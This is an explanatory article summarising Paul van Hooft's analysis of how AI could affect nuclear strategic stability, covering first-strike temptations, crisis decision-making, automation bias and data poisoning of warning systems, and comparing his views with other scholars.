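# Paul van Hooft on AI, nuclear deterrence and strategic stability

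## Who is Paul van Hooft, and what does he mean by strategic stability?

Paul van Hooft is a Dutch political scientist who studies nuclear deterrence, alliances and grand strategy, the way a state matches its military and diplomatic means to its long-term aims. He works in the Dutch office of RAND Europe, the European arm of the American research organisation RAND, and heads the RAND Europe Deterrence Initiative. Before that, at the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, he wrote about how new technologies, including AI, affect the balance between nuclear powers. That work is based on the idea of strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear rivals have no strong reason to strike first, either in general or under the pressure of a crisis.

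### Career and writings

Van Hooft studied war and alliances before he turned to nuclear weapons. His doctoral dissertation at the University of Amsterdam examined how the experience of war shapes a state's later grand strategy, and it won the 2016 prize of the Dutch and Flemish political science associations. From 2018 to 2020 he was a postdoctoral fellow in the Security Studies Program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, partly on a nuclear security fellowship. HCSS says he joined the think tank in 2020 and headed its programme on strategic stability, deterrence and arms control, as well as two programmes on Europe's foreign relations.

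He moved to RAND Europe between May and October 2024. HCSS's *Het nieuwe nucleaire tijdperk* (2024) ("The new nuclear age"), a round-up of his media appearances up to 6 May, still calls him an HCSS analyst. He was appearing for RAND Europe by 3 October, the day its Dutch office opened according to RAND Europe's *Strengthening Societal Resilience* (2024). His RAND biography gives no date for the move or for the start of the Deterrence Initiative.

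Three texts matter most for his views on AI. The February 2022 HCSS report *Shifting sands of strategic stability* (van Hooft, Boswinkel and Sweijs, 2022) treats AI as one of ten technologies that could upset the nuclear balance. The April 2023 paper *Good Fear, Bad Fear* (van Hooft and Ellison, 2023) is about how European weapons might push Russia back into arms control talks, but it also contains the fullest account of the theory behind the other two texts. *AI and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), an essay he wrote alone for the February 2024 issue of the Dutch journal *Atlantisch Perspectief*, warns about AI in the steps that lead up to a launch decision.

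This is a small part of what he has written. His RAND biography lists research fields including American grand strategy, Indo-Pacific security and military innovation, but not AI. In 2024 he wrote a chapter on Europe's responsibility for arms control for *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, published by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. His work since the move has centred on Europe and Russia. It includes an article by Wolford, Black and van Hooft (2025), *Can More British and French Nuclear Cooperation Help Deter Russia?*, and a webinar with Horton, van Hooft and colleagues (2025), *Can Europe Deter Russia?*. In June 2025 he opened a RAND Europe seminar series on nuclear deterrence with a talk on the subject's basic concepts. None of the twelve sessions held up to April 2026 was mainly about AI.

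### Why mutual vulnerability does not settle the matter

Nuclear deterrence works by threatening an attacker with losses greater than anything it could gain. The threat depends on being able to retaliate after being hit, which strategists call second-strike capability. If two rivals both have it, neither has much to gain from striking first. Even limited retaliation can deter. Britain and France keep comparatively small arsenals on the reasoning that losing even a few major cities would outweigh whatever an attacker hoped to win.

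Van Hooft doubts the political scientist Robert Jervis's argument, made in the 1980s, that the prospect of mutual destruction had brought about a "nuclear revolution" by taking away the great powers' incentive to fight major wars. He draws on later historical work by Keir Lieber, Daryl Press, Brendan Green and others. In van Hooft and Ellison's account, the United States never stopped working towards the ability to find and destroy Soviet, and later Russian, submarines, bombers and missile silos, even while it negotiated arms control with Moscow.

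Van Hooft's explanation is that leaders find mutual vulnerability hard to accept, because it leaves their own population exposed indefinitely to a state they distrust. They therefore look for ways to reduce the harm an enemy's nuclear weapons could do, a policy known as damage limitation. A state can try to destroy the weapons before launch, which is called counterforce, build defences to intercept them in flight, or attack the enemy's leaders, communications and warning systems so that the order to retaliate comes late or never.

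These methods are most useful in combination. Suppose a country has 100 warheads. A surprise attack destroys 90, the country fires the remaining ten, and interceptors stop eight of them, so two get through. A defence that can stop eight warheads is nearly useless against a first strike of 100, but very valuable to a state that plans to strike first and face only the surviving ten. This is why van Hooft and Ellison observe that missile defence can signal a commitment to a first strike, whatever its owner intends.

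The rival now has less confidence in its second strike and has to respond. It can build more warheads, reinforce its silos, put launchers on the move or hide them better, but all of that is expensive and some of it is technically hard. A state that cannot afford it has cheaper and more dangerous options: giving more commanders the authority to launch, keeping forces on high alert, or adopting launch-on-warning, which means firing as soon as sensors report incoming missiles.

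Even responses that look safer can increase the danger. Warheads bought to survive an attack can also be used to launch one, so a larger arsenal gives the other side more reason to fear a first strike. Better hiding places encourage the other side to invest in more weapons and greater precision. An arms race can start this way even when both governments only want to keep what they have.

On the paper's own evidence, vulnerability does not always lead to a build-up. Van Hooft and Ellison acknowledge that some scholars doubt arms races are historically common. They also note that Chinese leaders accepted for decades a nuclear force that arguably could not have survived a first strike, though this may be changing. That is a substantial exception, since under the theory this vulnerability should have set off a build-up much sooner. The theory better describes a pressure that governments can resist,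 at least for a while, than a law of how they behave.

### First-strike stability and crisis stability

Van Hooft divides strategic stability into two parts that differ mainly in time horizon. First-strike stability concerns the standing balance of forces. It exists when neither rival believes that either side could gain by destroying the other's arsenal first.

Cold War arms control theorists regarded large land-based missiles as destabilising, because an enemy knows where their fixed silos are and is tempted to attack them, and missile submarines as stabilising, because they are so hard to find. If one side learned to track the other's submarines reliably, first-strike stability would suffer even when the two governments had no particular quarrel.

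Crisis stability concerns the hours or days of a confrontation. It exists when states do not feel they must use their nuclear weapons quickly or lose them. It depends heavily on what people believe is happening, and they may be wrong. *AI and Nuclear Weapons* gives the example of a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo during the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Those on board believed an American warship was deliberately attacking them as part of the opening of a nuclear exchange. One officer insisted on surfacing first. The balance of arsenals had not changed that day, but misreading one encounter could have started a nuclear war.

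The 2022 report and the 2023 paper call the first part "deterrence stability", while the 2024 essay calls it "first-strike stability", a term that the RAND analysts Glenn Kent and David Thaler had used in 1989. The earlier definition requires that both sides trust their own ability to retaliate, and the later one that neither side sees an advantage in striking first. The change makes little difference to the argument, because in practice one condition is nearly always met when the other is.

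The definitions of crisis stability differ more. In 2022 it meant that states believe they could still retaliate even if they do not respond at once. In the 2024 essay it "denotes a situation where a nuclear-armed state does not escalate" to the nuclear level. Read literally, the 2024 definition would count the submarine incident as stable because nobody fired, though the essay plainly presents it as a narrow escape. The 2022 wording is better because it describes the pressure people are under, which can exist even in a crisis that ends well by luck.

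Keeping the two parts separate is useful because a measure that strengthens one can weaken the other. Launch-on-warning, the clearest case, protects a vulnerable arsenal against a planned first strike, since the missiles will have left before the attack lands, but it also shortens the time for checking whether the attack is real. Spreading launch authority among more commanders guards against an attack on the leadership but increases the number of people who could misjudge a situation. Van Hooft and Ellison make the same point about having more missiles, since each one adds to the chances of an accident or a misunderstanding.

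### Promises to protect allies

The theory described so far assumes that each state is defending only itself. Van Hooft has spent much of his career on the harder case of extended deterrence, in which a nuclear state promises to protect its allies, as the United States does with the other members of NATO.

Extended deterrence is hard to make credible once the enemy can strike back, because a threat to start a nuclear exchange over an ally's cities is less believable than a threat to retaliate for an attack on one's own. The 2022 report quotes the political scientist Richard Betts: "once basic deterrence becomes mutual, it negates extended deterrence by definition". In a Dutch radio programme summarised by HCSS, van Hooft said that during the Cold War the United States had to persuade its allies that it would sacrifice New York, Washington or Los Angeles for Paris, Bonn or The Hague.

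The United States tried to make up for this by stationing troops in Europe and repeatedly demonstrating its resolve. Because NATO planners thought the Soviet Union had stronger non-nuclear forces, they also had to consider using nuclear weapons early in a war. In van Hooft's reading, France built its own bomb because it doubted the American promise.

Extended deterrence also strengthens the desire for damage limitation. A president who might have to use nuclear weapons first to defend an ally has an interest in weakening the enemy's retaliation. Protecting allies can therefore destabilize the balance with the enemy, even when everyone involved regards the promise to protect them as purely defensive.

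He has some first-hand evidence that the problem persists, from interviews with dozens of current and former senior officials in Washington between 2018 and 2020. Van Hooft and colleagues cite those interviews and the Pentagon's 2018 review of nuclear policy for the claim that American officials implicitly accept that their conventional presence in Europe has become a weaker guarantee. Readers can't check the interviews, because the names and transcripts are not public, but the policy review also supports the claim, since it gave low-yield nuclear weapons a larger role in Europe.

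### The three nuclear ages

In *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, van Hooft places AI in a history of three nuclear ages. The first was the Cold War stand-off between the United States and the Soviet Union. Other countries had nuclear weapons, but far fewer than the superpowers. First-strike and crisis stability dominated strategic thinking.

In the second nuclear age, the main worry was who might get the bomb next. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, attention turned to terrorists and so-called rogue states. Deterrence assumes an opponent who is at least trying to be rational, and many people thought groups with apocalyptic beliefs would not fit that assumption. Whether a large arsenal could survive a first strike seemed less important.

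Nuclear weapons are important again in the third nuclear age. China's arsenal is growing, and India, Pakistan and North Korea now have nuclear weapons too. In April 2024 van Hooft told the foreign affairs committee of the Dutch lower house that arms control had been hard enough in the Cold War, with two superpowers and three or four smaller nuclear states. He added that the United States has to direct its arsenal at both Russia and China because it has allies to protect in Europe and Asia (HCSS, *Tweede Kamer rondetafelgesprek met Paul van Hooft*, 2024).

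Weapons that Washington builds with China in mind can also threaten Russia, a problem that did not arise with only two superpowers. Moscow has to plan for what those weapons can do, and one country's response may then alarm a third that had no part in the original dispute. The newer rivalries also lack the treaties and habits of communication that Washington and Moscow built over decades. Nuclear powers have traditionally kept hotlines to clear up misunderstandings, but according to HCSS's summary of one of his broadcasts, China often does not pick up.

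Van Hooft places AI in this third age because it affects what strategic stability depends on. It could help a state find hidden launchers and hit them more accurately, and it could shape how leaders interpret a rival's behaviour in a crisis. Neither would have mattered as much when the main fear was a terrorist group with a single stolen bomb. Now that several nuclear states are watching one another and worrying whether their forces would survive, even the belief that one of them has gained such an advantage can restart the cycle of fear and response.

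The boundaries between the ages are loose. The essay counts India's and Pakistan's arsenals among the marks of the third age, although both countries tested nuclear weapons in 1998, before the attacks it uses to illustrate the second. The scheme makes more sense as a record of what worried strategists than as a chronology.

Van Hooft has not always divided the nuclear era into three ages. The 2022 report calls the whole period since the Cold War a "second nuclear age", a phrase it takes from a 2012 book by Paul Bracken. That second age already has the three-way contest between the United States, Russia and China at its centre, with the regional nuclear powers around it. By 2024 he had separated out the years of worry about terrorists and rogue states and moved the great-power contest into a third age, but the essay describes much the same world as the report.

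## How could AI make a first nuclear strike more tempting?

A first strike becomes more tempting when a state thinks it can find and destroy nearly all of its rival's nuclear weapons before they launch. Van Hooft's fullest account of how technology might create that belief is the 2022 HCSS report *Shifting Sands*. He and his colleagues assessed ten technologies: hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre while flying at more than five times the speed of sound; anti-satellite weapons; directed-energy weapons such as lasers; missiles that can carry either a nuclear or a conventional warhead; missile defence; offensive cyber capabilities; lethal autonomous weapons; remote sensing; AI; and command systems that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. They relied on desk research, expert interviews and repeated team discussions, and an outside specialist reviewed the results.

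AI is an odd item on this list because it can't destroy anything by itself. The authors treat it as an enabler that makes weapons faster and more precise. AI could combine data from different sensors, redirect a missile in flight, coordinate many weapons in one battle, and let drones or cyber tools work with less supervision. Its effect therefore depends on what a state already owns. A country with excellent image-recognition software but no satellites or accurate missiles gains very little against a nuclear rival.

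### From sensors to a disarming strike

Mobile launchers survive because the enemy doesn't know where they are. Satellites with cameras, radar and infrared sensors can help find them, as can intercepted radio signals and drones that stay in the air for more than a day. Much of this equipment is now available commercially, including to smaller countries. But one source is rarely enough to locate a launcher. Clouds block cameras, drones have to return to base, and a launcher-sized object in a radar image may be a lorry.

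Data fusion means putting such clues together. Human analysts can do this for a handful of sites, but they can't keep up with images and signals from a whole country. An AI system could search all of it for patterns, such as which garages empty before an exercise and which roads the vehicles then take. Van Hooft and colleagues say AI multiplies the effect of sensor improvements that were already making it harder to protect nuclear forces by hiding, hardening or moving them.

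In his 2024 essay, van Hooft says that machine learning might locate silos, aircraft, mobile launchers "or perhaps even submarines". Submarines are harder to find because water blocks most of the signals satellites rely on, and better analysis doesn't help much if the sensors have picked up nothing.

Once the attacker has found a launcher, it has to hit it. Planners used to assume that only a nuclear warhead was powerful enough to destroy a launcher without a direct hit. Conventional missiles are now accurate enough to destroy some launchers, so a leader could attack a nuclear arsenal without using a nuclear weapon. A mobile launcher may drive away before the missile arrives, so it helps to be able to redirect the missile in flight.

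Missile defence comes last, to stop any missiles that survive the first strike and are launched in retaliation. AI could help it detect and track them sooner. According to the essay, automated defences could also make a government think it can absorb a nuclear attack.

### How good would the attack have to be?

A hypothetical example, not taken from van Hooft, illustrates the accuracy required. Suppose a country has 50 mobile launchers and no submarines, and an attacker has the same chance of destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The expected number of survivors is 50 times the chance that any one launcher survives. The chance that none survives is the chance of destroying one launcher, raised to the 50th power.

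| Chance of destroying each launcher | Expected survivors | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 10 | about 0.001% |
| 0.95 | 2.5 | about 8% |
| 0.99 | 0.5 | about 61% |

Raising the chance of destroying each launcher from 0.80 to 0.95 cuts the expected number of survivors by three-quarters, but the attacker still has a 92% chance of leaving at least one intact. Going from 0.95 to 0.99 improves the odds of destroying every launcher far more. A small improvement from AI would therefore matter little to a state at 0.80 but a great deal to one already at 0.95. Missile defence has a similar effect. If each launcher carries one warhead and interceptors stop half of the surviving missiles, an attacker at 0.95 has a 28% chance that no warhead lands, up from 8%.

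A 95% chance of destroying a launcher is hard to reach because the attacker has to find it, track it and then destroy it. If those steps work 98%, 98% and 99% of the time, the combined chance is only about 95%. To get to 99%, each step would have to work about 99.7% of the time. Even then, there is a 39% chance that at least one launcher survives, which may be enough to deter the attack.

Each launcher's fate would not really be independent, because the same satellites, software and intelligence would guide the whole attack, so errors would tend to occur together. In an extreme case, the attacker's system might have an 80% chance of working perfectly and a 20% chance of failing completely, perhaps because one type of decoy fools it everywhere. The expected number of survivors is still ten, but the chance that none survives rises from 0.001% to 80%, and there is a 20% chance that all 50 survive.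 A desperate leader might find this gamble more attractive than an attack that is almost certain to leave some launchers intact.

The example also leaves out time, as the remaining crews may scatter or fire once the first explosions occur. No government could know the true probability beforehand, because nobody has ever tried such an attack.

### Believing in an advantage can be enough

That uncertainty is central to van Hooft's argument. In the 2024 essay he says AI could give a state a first-strike advantage "or create the perception that they have such an advantage". A government that overrates its own software may attempt a strike that fails, while one that overrates its rival's may build more warheads or plan to launch on warning. Overrating a rival is easy because a government can see the rival's satellites fairly well but not how good its analysis is.

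A later HCSS report, to which van Hooft contributed but not as a lead author, offers some support. In *Deterring or Spiralling?*, Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto (2025) argue that AI may affect stability mainly through the uncertainty it creates, not through how well it works. They report that in several closed sessions senior American officials could not name any specific Chinese military programme behind their concerns about AI. The officials may have been unwilling to discuss secret intelligence, but if they had no specific programme in mind, their concerns went well beyond the evidence.

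Each side also has reasons to deceive the other, and the essay describes two ways to do so by feeding a rival's AI bad data. One is to make the AI miss real launchers, which is a new form of camouflage. The other is to make it detect launchers that don't exist, which might appeal to a weaker state that doubts its arsenal would survive. Van Hooft warns that hiding launchers could make their owner overconfident and that faking them could set off a build-up on the other side.

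Deception may not need to be sophisticated. Ellison and colleagues cite NATO research in which automated systems mistook tanks for cars and missed tents, and basic camouflage fooled advanced infrared sensors. These failures involved ordinary military objects, whereas a disarming strike would need near-perfect tracking.

### What the 2022 scores measure

Van Hooft and colleagues also scored each technology low, medium or high at four stages to find where governments could best intervene. Production is how feasible it is for a state to make the technology itself, and proliferation is how likely it is to spread to others. Deployment covers the physical requirements for putting it into service, such as launch platforms, supporting systems and technical skills. Employment covers the non-physical obstacles to using it, such as military organisation, doctrine and moral norms.

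| Technology | Production | Proliferation | Deployment | Employment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | Low | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Hypersonic missiles | Low | Low | Medium | High |
| Remote sensing | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Dual-capable command systems | High | Medium | High | High |

A high score means that something is easy or likely, not that it is dangerous. Dual-capable command systems score high on production because a nuclear power only has to connect nuclear and conventional networks it already runs. Hypersonic missiles are very hard to build and have almost no commercial uses, but they fit the major powers' existing war plans, so using them would require few changes.

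AI scores low for production because it requires large amounts of data, scarce engineers and advanced chips. A new chip factory cost between $7 billion and $14 billion at the time. Testing is another obstacle, since armed forces can't rehearse under real wartime conditions against an enemy trying to fool the system. AI scores low for employment because armies would have to change their recruitment, planning and doctrine, and because there are legal and ethical objections.

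The authors scored only uses of AI that could affect the nuclear balance, such as tracking submarines. They acknowledge that simple autonomous weapons and logistics software are much easier to make. That choice is reasonable, but readers could easily mistake the production score for a judgement on AI in general.

The employment score has a bigger problem. AI gets the same four scores as anti-satellite weapons and lethal autonomous weapons, even though the report's main claim about AI is that it works through other systems. An air force that adds AI to its satellite analysis doesn't decide separately whether to use AI in war. It keeps using its satellites, and remote sensing scores high for employment. So the obstacles to using AI in the way that could lead to a first strike are probably weaker than AI's own score suggests.

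### The proposed controls on AI

To slow the spread of military AI, van Hooft and colleagues recommend export controls on narrow categories of software, algorithms and datasets. They expect strict controls on the machines that make advanced chips to be more effective, because these machines are large, easy to identify and made in very few countries, including the Netherlands. They would restrict the chips only for particular buyers and uses. They also suggest limiting the spread of expertise, for instance through obligations in employment contracts. They warn that broad controls on AI software would hold back civilian research and would achieve little if other countries could produce the same software.

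Other proposals concern how armed forces would run the systems:

- Keep humans in the loop, train operators strictly, and specify when a weaker form of human control is legitimate.
- Deploy only thoroughly tested systems, and require them to cross-check their findings.
- Separate early warning from command and control, so that a false alarm cannot pass straight into an order.
- Lower the alert levels of AI-enabled weapons, to avoid a military version of a "flash crash", the sudden market collapse that automated trading can cause.

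The authors also favour industry codes of conduct, legal reviews of new weapons and open statements of national policy.

Most of these measures would reduce accidents but do much less to prevent a deliberate strike on a rival's nuclear forces, since a state can keep a human in charge of every decision and still use AI to find the rival's launchers. A government that fears such a strike might resist lowering its alert level, because high alert is one of the cheaper ways to protect a vulnerable arsenal.

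The report's short section on remote sensing covers the measures most directly relevant to finding launchers. The authors consider tight control of that technology both unlikely and undesirable, partly because governments and outside researchers use satellite images to verify arms control agreements. They recommend keeping export controls up to date and making the threatened forces more resilient. So the 2022 agenda relies largely on nuclear states protecting their own weapons against the threat to first-strike stability that worries van Hooft most. That protection can itself contribute to an arms race.

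### How real is the danger?

Andrew Futter, a professor at the University of Leicester, argues that some of the nuclear challenges posed by new technology are "more marginal, established and manageable" than people often suggest, and that politics matters more than technology. He makes this case in *Explaining the Nuclear Challenges Posed by Emerging and Disruptive Technology* (2021), a paper he wrote for the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium.

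His case against exaggeration is strongest on hypersonic missiles. Many ballistic missiles already travel at hypersonic speeds, and some can manoeuvre. Hypersonic glide vehicles slow down as they descend, which may make them easier for some defences to intercept. Van Hooft and colleagues, by contrast, call hypersonic missiles highly suited to a first strike because they leave little warning time.

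The two works are closer on the wider argument. Futter also thinks these technologies matter more in combination than individually, which is similar to the idea of AI as an enabler. He takes seriously Keir Lieber and Daryl Press's claim that better sensors and accuracy have made nuclear forces more vulnerable, but adds that this varies by country.

*Shifting Sands* should give that last point more attention. Ellison and colleagues write that early-warning systems in the United States, Russia or China would almost certainly detect a surprise attack, and that missile submarines could still retaliate. Smaller arsenals are more exposed. *Shifting Sands* says India might be able to disarm Pakistan's strategic forces before they launch, which gives Pakistan an incentive to use its weapons early.

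For the 2025 report, HCSS asked 25 security experts from several regions to rate, on a scale of 1 to 5, the effect of five technologies on a series of military tasks. The figures below are the share of experts who chose 4 or 5.

| Task | Hypersonic missiles | Space capabilities | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| First strike against nuclear forces | 68% | 62% | 24% |
| Surprise attack without warning | 56% | 47% | 19% |
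| Disrupting an enemy's targeting and analysis | 16% | 81% | 66% |
| Deceiving an enemy's sensors | 4% | 38% | 52% |

This result appears to weaken the claim that AI makes a first strike more tempting, because these experts mostly see AI as a way to confuse an enemy rather than disarm one. But there were so few respondents that 24% is only five or six people, and their answers are opinions about wars that haven't happened.

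The survey's format can also understate the importance of a technology that works by enabling others. The experts rated AI and space capabilities separately, but satellites help hunt launchers only if someone can process the data they collect, and van Hooft expects AI to do that. Some of the 62% for space capabilities may therefore belong to AI. The survey better supports the narrower claim that AI alone won't produce a first-strike capability, which van Hooft and colleagues had already made in 2022.

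Ellison and colleagues are less helpful on submarines, because their report makes conflicting claims about them. They write that states can track nuclear submarines and mobile launchers in real time with AI-assisted sensors, but they also argue that submarines undermine any damage-limitation strategy because submarines are so hard to target. For the first claim they cite a 2020 article by Christopher Chyba, which is older than *Shifting Sands* and so isn't evidence of a breakthrough since then. The second claim fits much better with the rest of their report.

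They describe research on swarms of small satellites that could gather over an area and follow several moving targets, which would help a state keep track of mobile launchers. They also describe Agatha, a project involving the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which uses AI to tell military satellites from commercial ones by small differences in their behaviour. A state could use that knowledge to blind its rival's early warning at the start of an attack. Both examples show where research is heading, but neither demonstrates that a state can follow a whole force of launchers at once.

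### Which scores still hold?

The low score for production still looks right for tracking submarines, the hardest of the uses van Hooft and colleagues considered. It looks too low for analysing satellite images, where armed forces can adapt commercial software. The medium score for deployment is also justified, since AI still depends on sensors, communications and accurate weapons. The high score for producing dual-capable command systems is justified too, because it described networks that already existed.

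Proliferation is harder to rate in one word. The 2022 paper rated it medium because algorithms spread easily while chips and datasets do not. Since then, companies have released powerful models that anyone can download, which moves the rating for software towards high. Customs officers can still stop shipments of advanced chips, so separate ratings for software and hardware would now be more useful.

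The low score for employment now looks the least accurate. Ellison and colleagues point to Gospel and Lavender, two systems that Israel has used to select targets in Gaza. According to the press reports they cite, officers did not have to examine closely why the software had chosen a target. Those were conventional strikes, so they are weak evidence of whether a government would trust AI with an attack on a nuclear arsenal. But they show that organisational habits and ethical objections can give way quickly once a military finds AI useful for choosing targets.

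## What could AI do to human decisions in a nuclear crisis?

In his 2024 essay *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, van Hooft says he thinks AI is most dangerous before anyone decides to launch, when software helps determine what leaders believe is happening. He sees little sign that leaders want a machine that fires nuclear weapons on its own. Most nuclear powers leave the decision to a single "nuclear monarch", and leaders have rarely delegated it even to their own officers, so they are unlikely to delegate it to a computer.

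Van Hooft worries instead about AI entering, partly unnoticed, the work that leads up to the launch decision. A president could keep sole authority to launch and still be reacting to a threat that software had picked out, ranked and described.

Van Hooft lists four areas where AI could be used, taken from the security scholar James Johnson's book *AI and the Bomb* (2023): command and control, missile delivery, conventional attacks on nuclear forces, and early warning and intelligence. Missile delivery and conventional attacks matter mostly for a first strike. In a crisis, leaders depend more on early warning and intelligence, where AI could search images, radar and sonar for patterns in a rival's behaviour. Van Hooft doesn't expect command and control to be the first area where states use AI directly, though AI could help protect its networks from cyberattack.

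### How software could mislead the people in charge

In the 2022 report, van Hooft and colleagues warn that AI shortens the time for decisions inside nuclear command systems, so people can't follow each step and correct mistakes. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) writes that leaders may also fear losing a conventional war before they can make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. They might then adopt launch-on-warning or let commanders fire without further orders. People under time pressure also rely more on quick intuition.

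Some states already have almost no time to decide in a crisis. India fired supersonic cruise missiles at Pakistan in May 2025, and one strike hit an air base near Pakistan's nuclear command centres. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, cite an adviser to Pakistan's prime minister who said the country had 30 to 45 seconds to judge whether an incoming missile carried a nuclear warhead. Geography and missile speed caused this time pressure, but it makes software that offers an instant answer very attractive.

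The second difficulty is that users, and sometimes even designers, can't see how an AI system reached its conclusion, and nobody has time to go through its data during a crisis. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) adds in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025) that a system can influence leaders without recommending anything, because the layout and wording of its output affect how they read a situation. The paper also distinguishes predictions based on physics, such as where a missile will land, from predictions about a rival's intentions. AI may be good at the first and bad at the second, but leaders most need to know a rival's intentions in a crisis.

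People also tend to accept a machine's output without proper scrutiny, which researchers call automation bias. Van Hooft calls AI findings "psychologically seductive" because people think of machines as objective. Better explanations of how the software works would not entirely solve the problem, since SIPRI points out that users who fully understand a system may still lack the time to check it.

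An enemy can poison the data an AI system uses. Van Hooft compares this to the contest between radars and jammers, in which each improvement on one side prompts a countermeasure on the other.

### A false alarm and a missed warning

*AI and Nuclear Weapons* defines a false positive as detecting weapons that don't exist and a false negative as missing real ones. The same errors can affect warnings of an attack.

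Suppose an AI system looks for signs that a rival is preparing to launch. It raises the alarm on 99% of the days when the rival is preparing and on 1% of the days when it isn't. Suppose also that, even in a crisis, the rival is preparing on only one day in 1,000. Over 100,000 days, the system would raise 99 correct alarms and 999 false ones. Only 9% of its alarms would be correct, but an official told that the system was "99% accurate" might treat each one as almost certain.

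If a second system had the same error rates but its mistakes were independent, the chance of a real threat when both raised the alarm would be about 91%. But if both systems drew on the same corrupted data and always made the same mistakes, the chance would still be 9%.

A false positive could backfire on a weak state that wants to look better armed if, in a crisis, its rival concluded that an attack was coming and struck first. Van Hooft also worries that terrorists or rogue states with apocalyptic beliefs, even without nuclear weapons of their own, might use deepfakes or poisoned data to make two nuclear powers fight. According to Su and colleagues, Chinese and American experts have identified a similar danger from third parties that use cyber operations to provoke a conflict.

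Van Hooft doesn't explain how such a group would get into a nuclear power's classified sensor networks, which would presumably be the hardest part. Public information may offer an easier way in, since military decision-support systems also use open-source intelligence, according to SIPRI.

A state planning a surprise attack would benefit from a false negative. Suppose it corrupted the data so that the system in the example missed half of real launch preparations instead of 1%. On a day without an alarm, the chance that the state was preparing to launch would rise from about one in 99,000 to one in 2,000. Officials who didn't know about the tampering would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 50.

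A frightened state might do the same thing only to hide its launchers, but the tampering could still look like preparation for a first strike if the other side discovered it. Even the suspicion of manipulation could do harm. In the 2022 report, van Hooft and colleagues note that AI-generated disinformation might encourage first strikes by undermining trust in intelligence. Leaders who distrust their intelligence may also dismiss accurate evidence that no attack is coming.

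### What the near misses of 1962 and 1983 show

Van Hooft uses two Cold War incidents to show the value of human judgement. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, an officer on a Soviet submarine insisted on surfacing before anyone fired the nuclear torpedo. In 1983, Soviet satellites appeared to detect an American missile launch, but the officer on watch, Stanislav Petrov, decided that the data did not fit what an American attack would look like. Horowitz writes that Petrov correctly reported a malfunction to his superiors instead of an attack.

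Only the 1983 case involved a person correcting a machine. In 1962 people made the mistake, and one officer's judgement prevented the consequences. The 1962 incident is therefore a better argument for having someone present who can object than for preferring people to machines.

Automation might remove human restraint from a crisis. The 2022 report repeats a thought experiment by Horowitz, who asks readers to imagine the Cuban Missile Crisis with American warships that could operate on their own once activated. A human captain might notice that a submarine's crew was panicking and back off, but a ship following its programming might not.

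Petrov's case is closer to van Hooft's concern, although the Soviet system did not use machine learning. Petrov could doubt the satellites because he had his own idea of what a real attack would look like. Someone in his position today might find it harder to doubt an AI system that had been reliable for years. Horowitz adds that a government might employ fewer watch officers if it trusted the software completely. The software would have to learn from simulated attacks, because there are hardly any real ones to study, and a simulation may leave out whatever causes the next false alarm.

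Van Hooft writes that human judgement proved correct in both incidents "and other known cases". The incidents show that one person can stop a disaster, but they don't prove that people are more reliable than machines. A misjudgement that started a nuclear war would not appear on a list of near misses, so the list would contain only successes however often people fail. Two cases are also very few. Even if people made the right choice only one time in four, they would get two in a row right about 6% of the time.

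### Four routes to a war nobody intended

In *Pathways to Disaster*, van Hooft, Ellison and Sweijs (2023) discuss these problems in the context of Russia's war against Ukraine. They examine inadvertent escalation, which they define as nuclear use resulting from deliberate conventional actions not meant to provoke it. This would include a Ukrainian or NATO strike that Russia mistook for an attack on its nuclear forces, but not a false alarm like the one in 1983, when nobody had taken any military action.

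They take three routes from political scientist Barry Posen's work on the Cold War and add a fourth, entanglement. They judge how much more dangerous each has become since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022.

| Route | What goes wrong | Increase in risk | Link to AI in the paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security dilemma | A defensive action looks offensive | Moderate | AI speeds up missile defence until people struggle to read a rival's signals |
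| Military organisations | Armed forces favour offensive plans, resist civilian control and make mistakes | High | None |
| Complex information | Damaged or overloaded systems give leaders a false picture | Moderate | None directly, though networked sensors add to the overload |
| Entanglement | An attack on conventional forces also threatens nuclear ones | Limited | AI adds to the complexity of warning and defence systems |

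Posen's example of the security dilemma is an American plan from the 1980s to hunt Soviet missile submarines in a war. The US Navy considered its aims defensive, but Moscow could have concluded that Washington was destroying its ability to retaliate. The plan also shows the trouble with military organisations, since the navy wanted a larger role in a war that NATO expected to fight mainly on land and in the air.

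The two routes without a direct AI link can easily be extended to AI, but these extensions are inferences, not the authors' claims. A secretive nuclear force might adopt AI tools that political leaders know little about. Software that summarises thousands of reports might relieve an overloaded headquarters, or it might omit a crucial report.

The authors gave entanglement the smallest increase because the danger was already serious before the invasion. Russia has launched conventional attacks on Ukraine from bases that also host nuclear-capable bombers. Ukraine hit one of these bases, Engels, with drones in December 2022, and Russia moved at least six bombers elsewhere. Su and colleagues report that AI-guided Ukrainian drones damaged Russian early-warning radar sites, early-warning aircraft and strategic bombers in 2024 and 2025. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, so even direct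 damage to nuclear-related forces doesn't automatically lead to nuclear use.

AI has only a minor place in *Pathways to Disaster*. The authors see the largest increase in risk in Russia's military organisation, because of the strain of the war, tense relations with the Kremlin and an increasingly isolated nuclear elite. Their nine recommendations include practising for inadvertent escalation in NATO exercises, seeking contact with the Russian armed forces and being careful with cyber tools that could damage Russian command systems, but none is specifically about AI. They also say they can't make strong predictions of probability, so the ratings are judgements based on public information.

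### Could AI make a crisis safer?

In a footnote to the 2022 report, van Hooft and colleagues concede that AI might reduce human error in a crisis, a possibility the 2024 essay does not return to. They also doubt that commanders would willingly give up control, though competition might push them to delegate more.

Horowitz gives much more weight to the possibility that software may perform better than tired, angry or badly trained people, who make fatal mistakes. Armed forces test their systems strictly because they want them to work, and leaders dislike anything that limits their control over escalation. AI might also give leaders more time to decide. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and analysts need eight minutes to confirm the launch, leaders have 17 minutes left. If software confirmed the launch in two minutes, they would have 23. They would lose this gain if the government used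 the extra minutes to plan a faster launch instead of a longer discussion.

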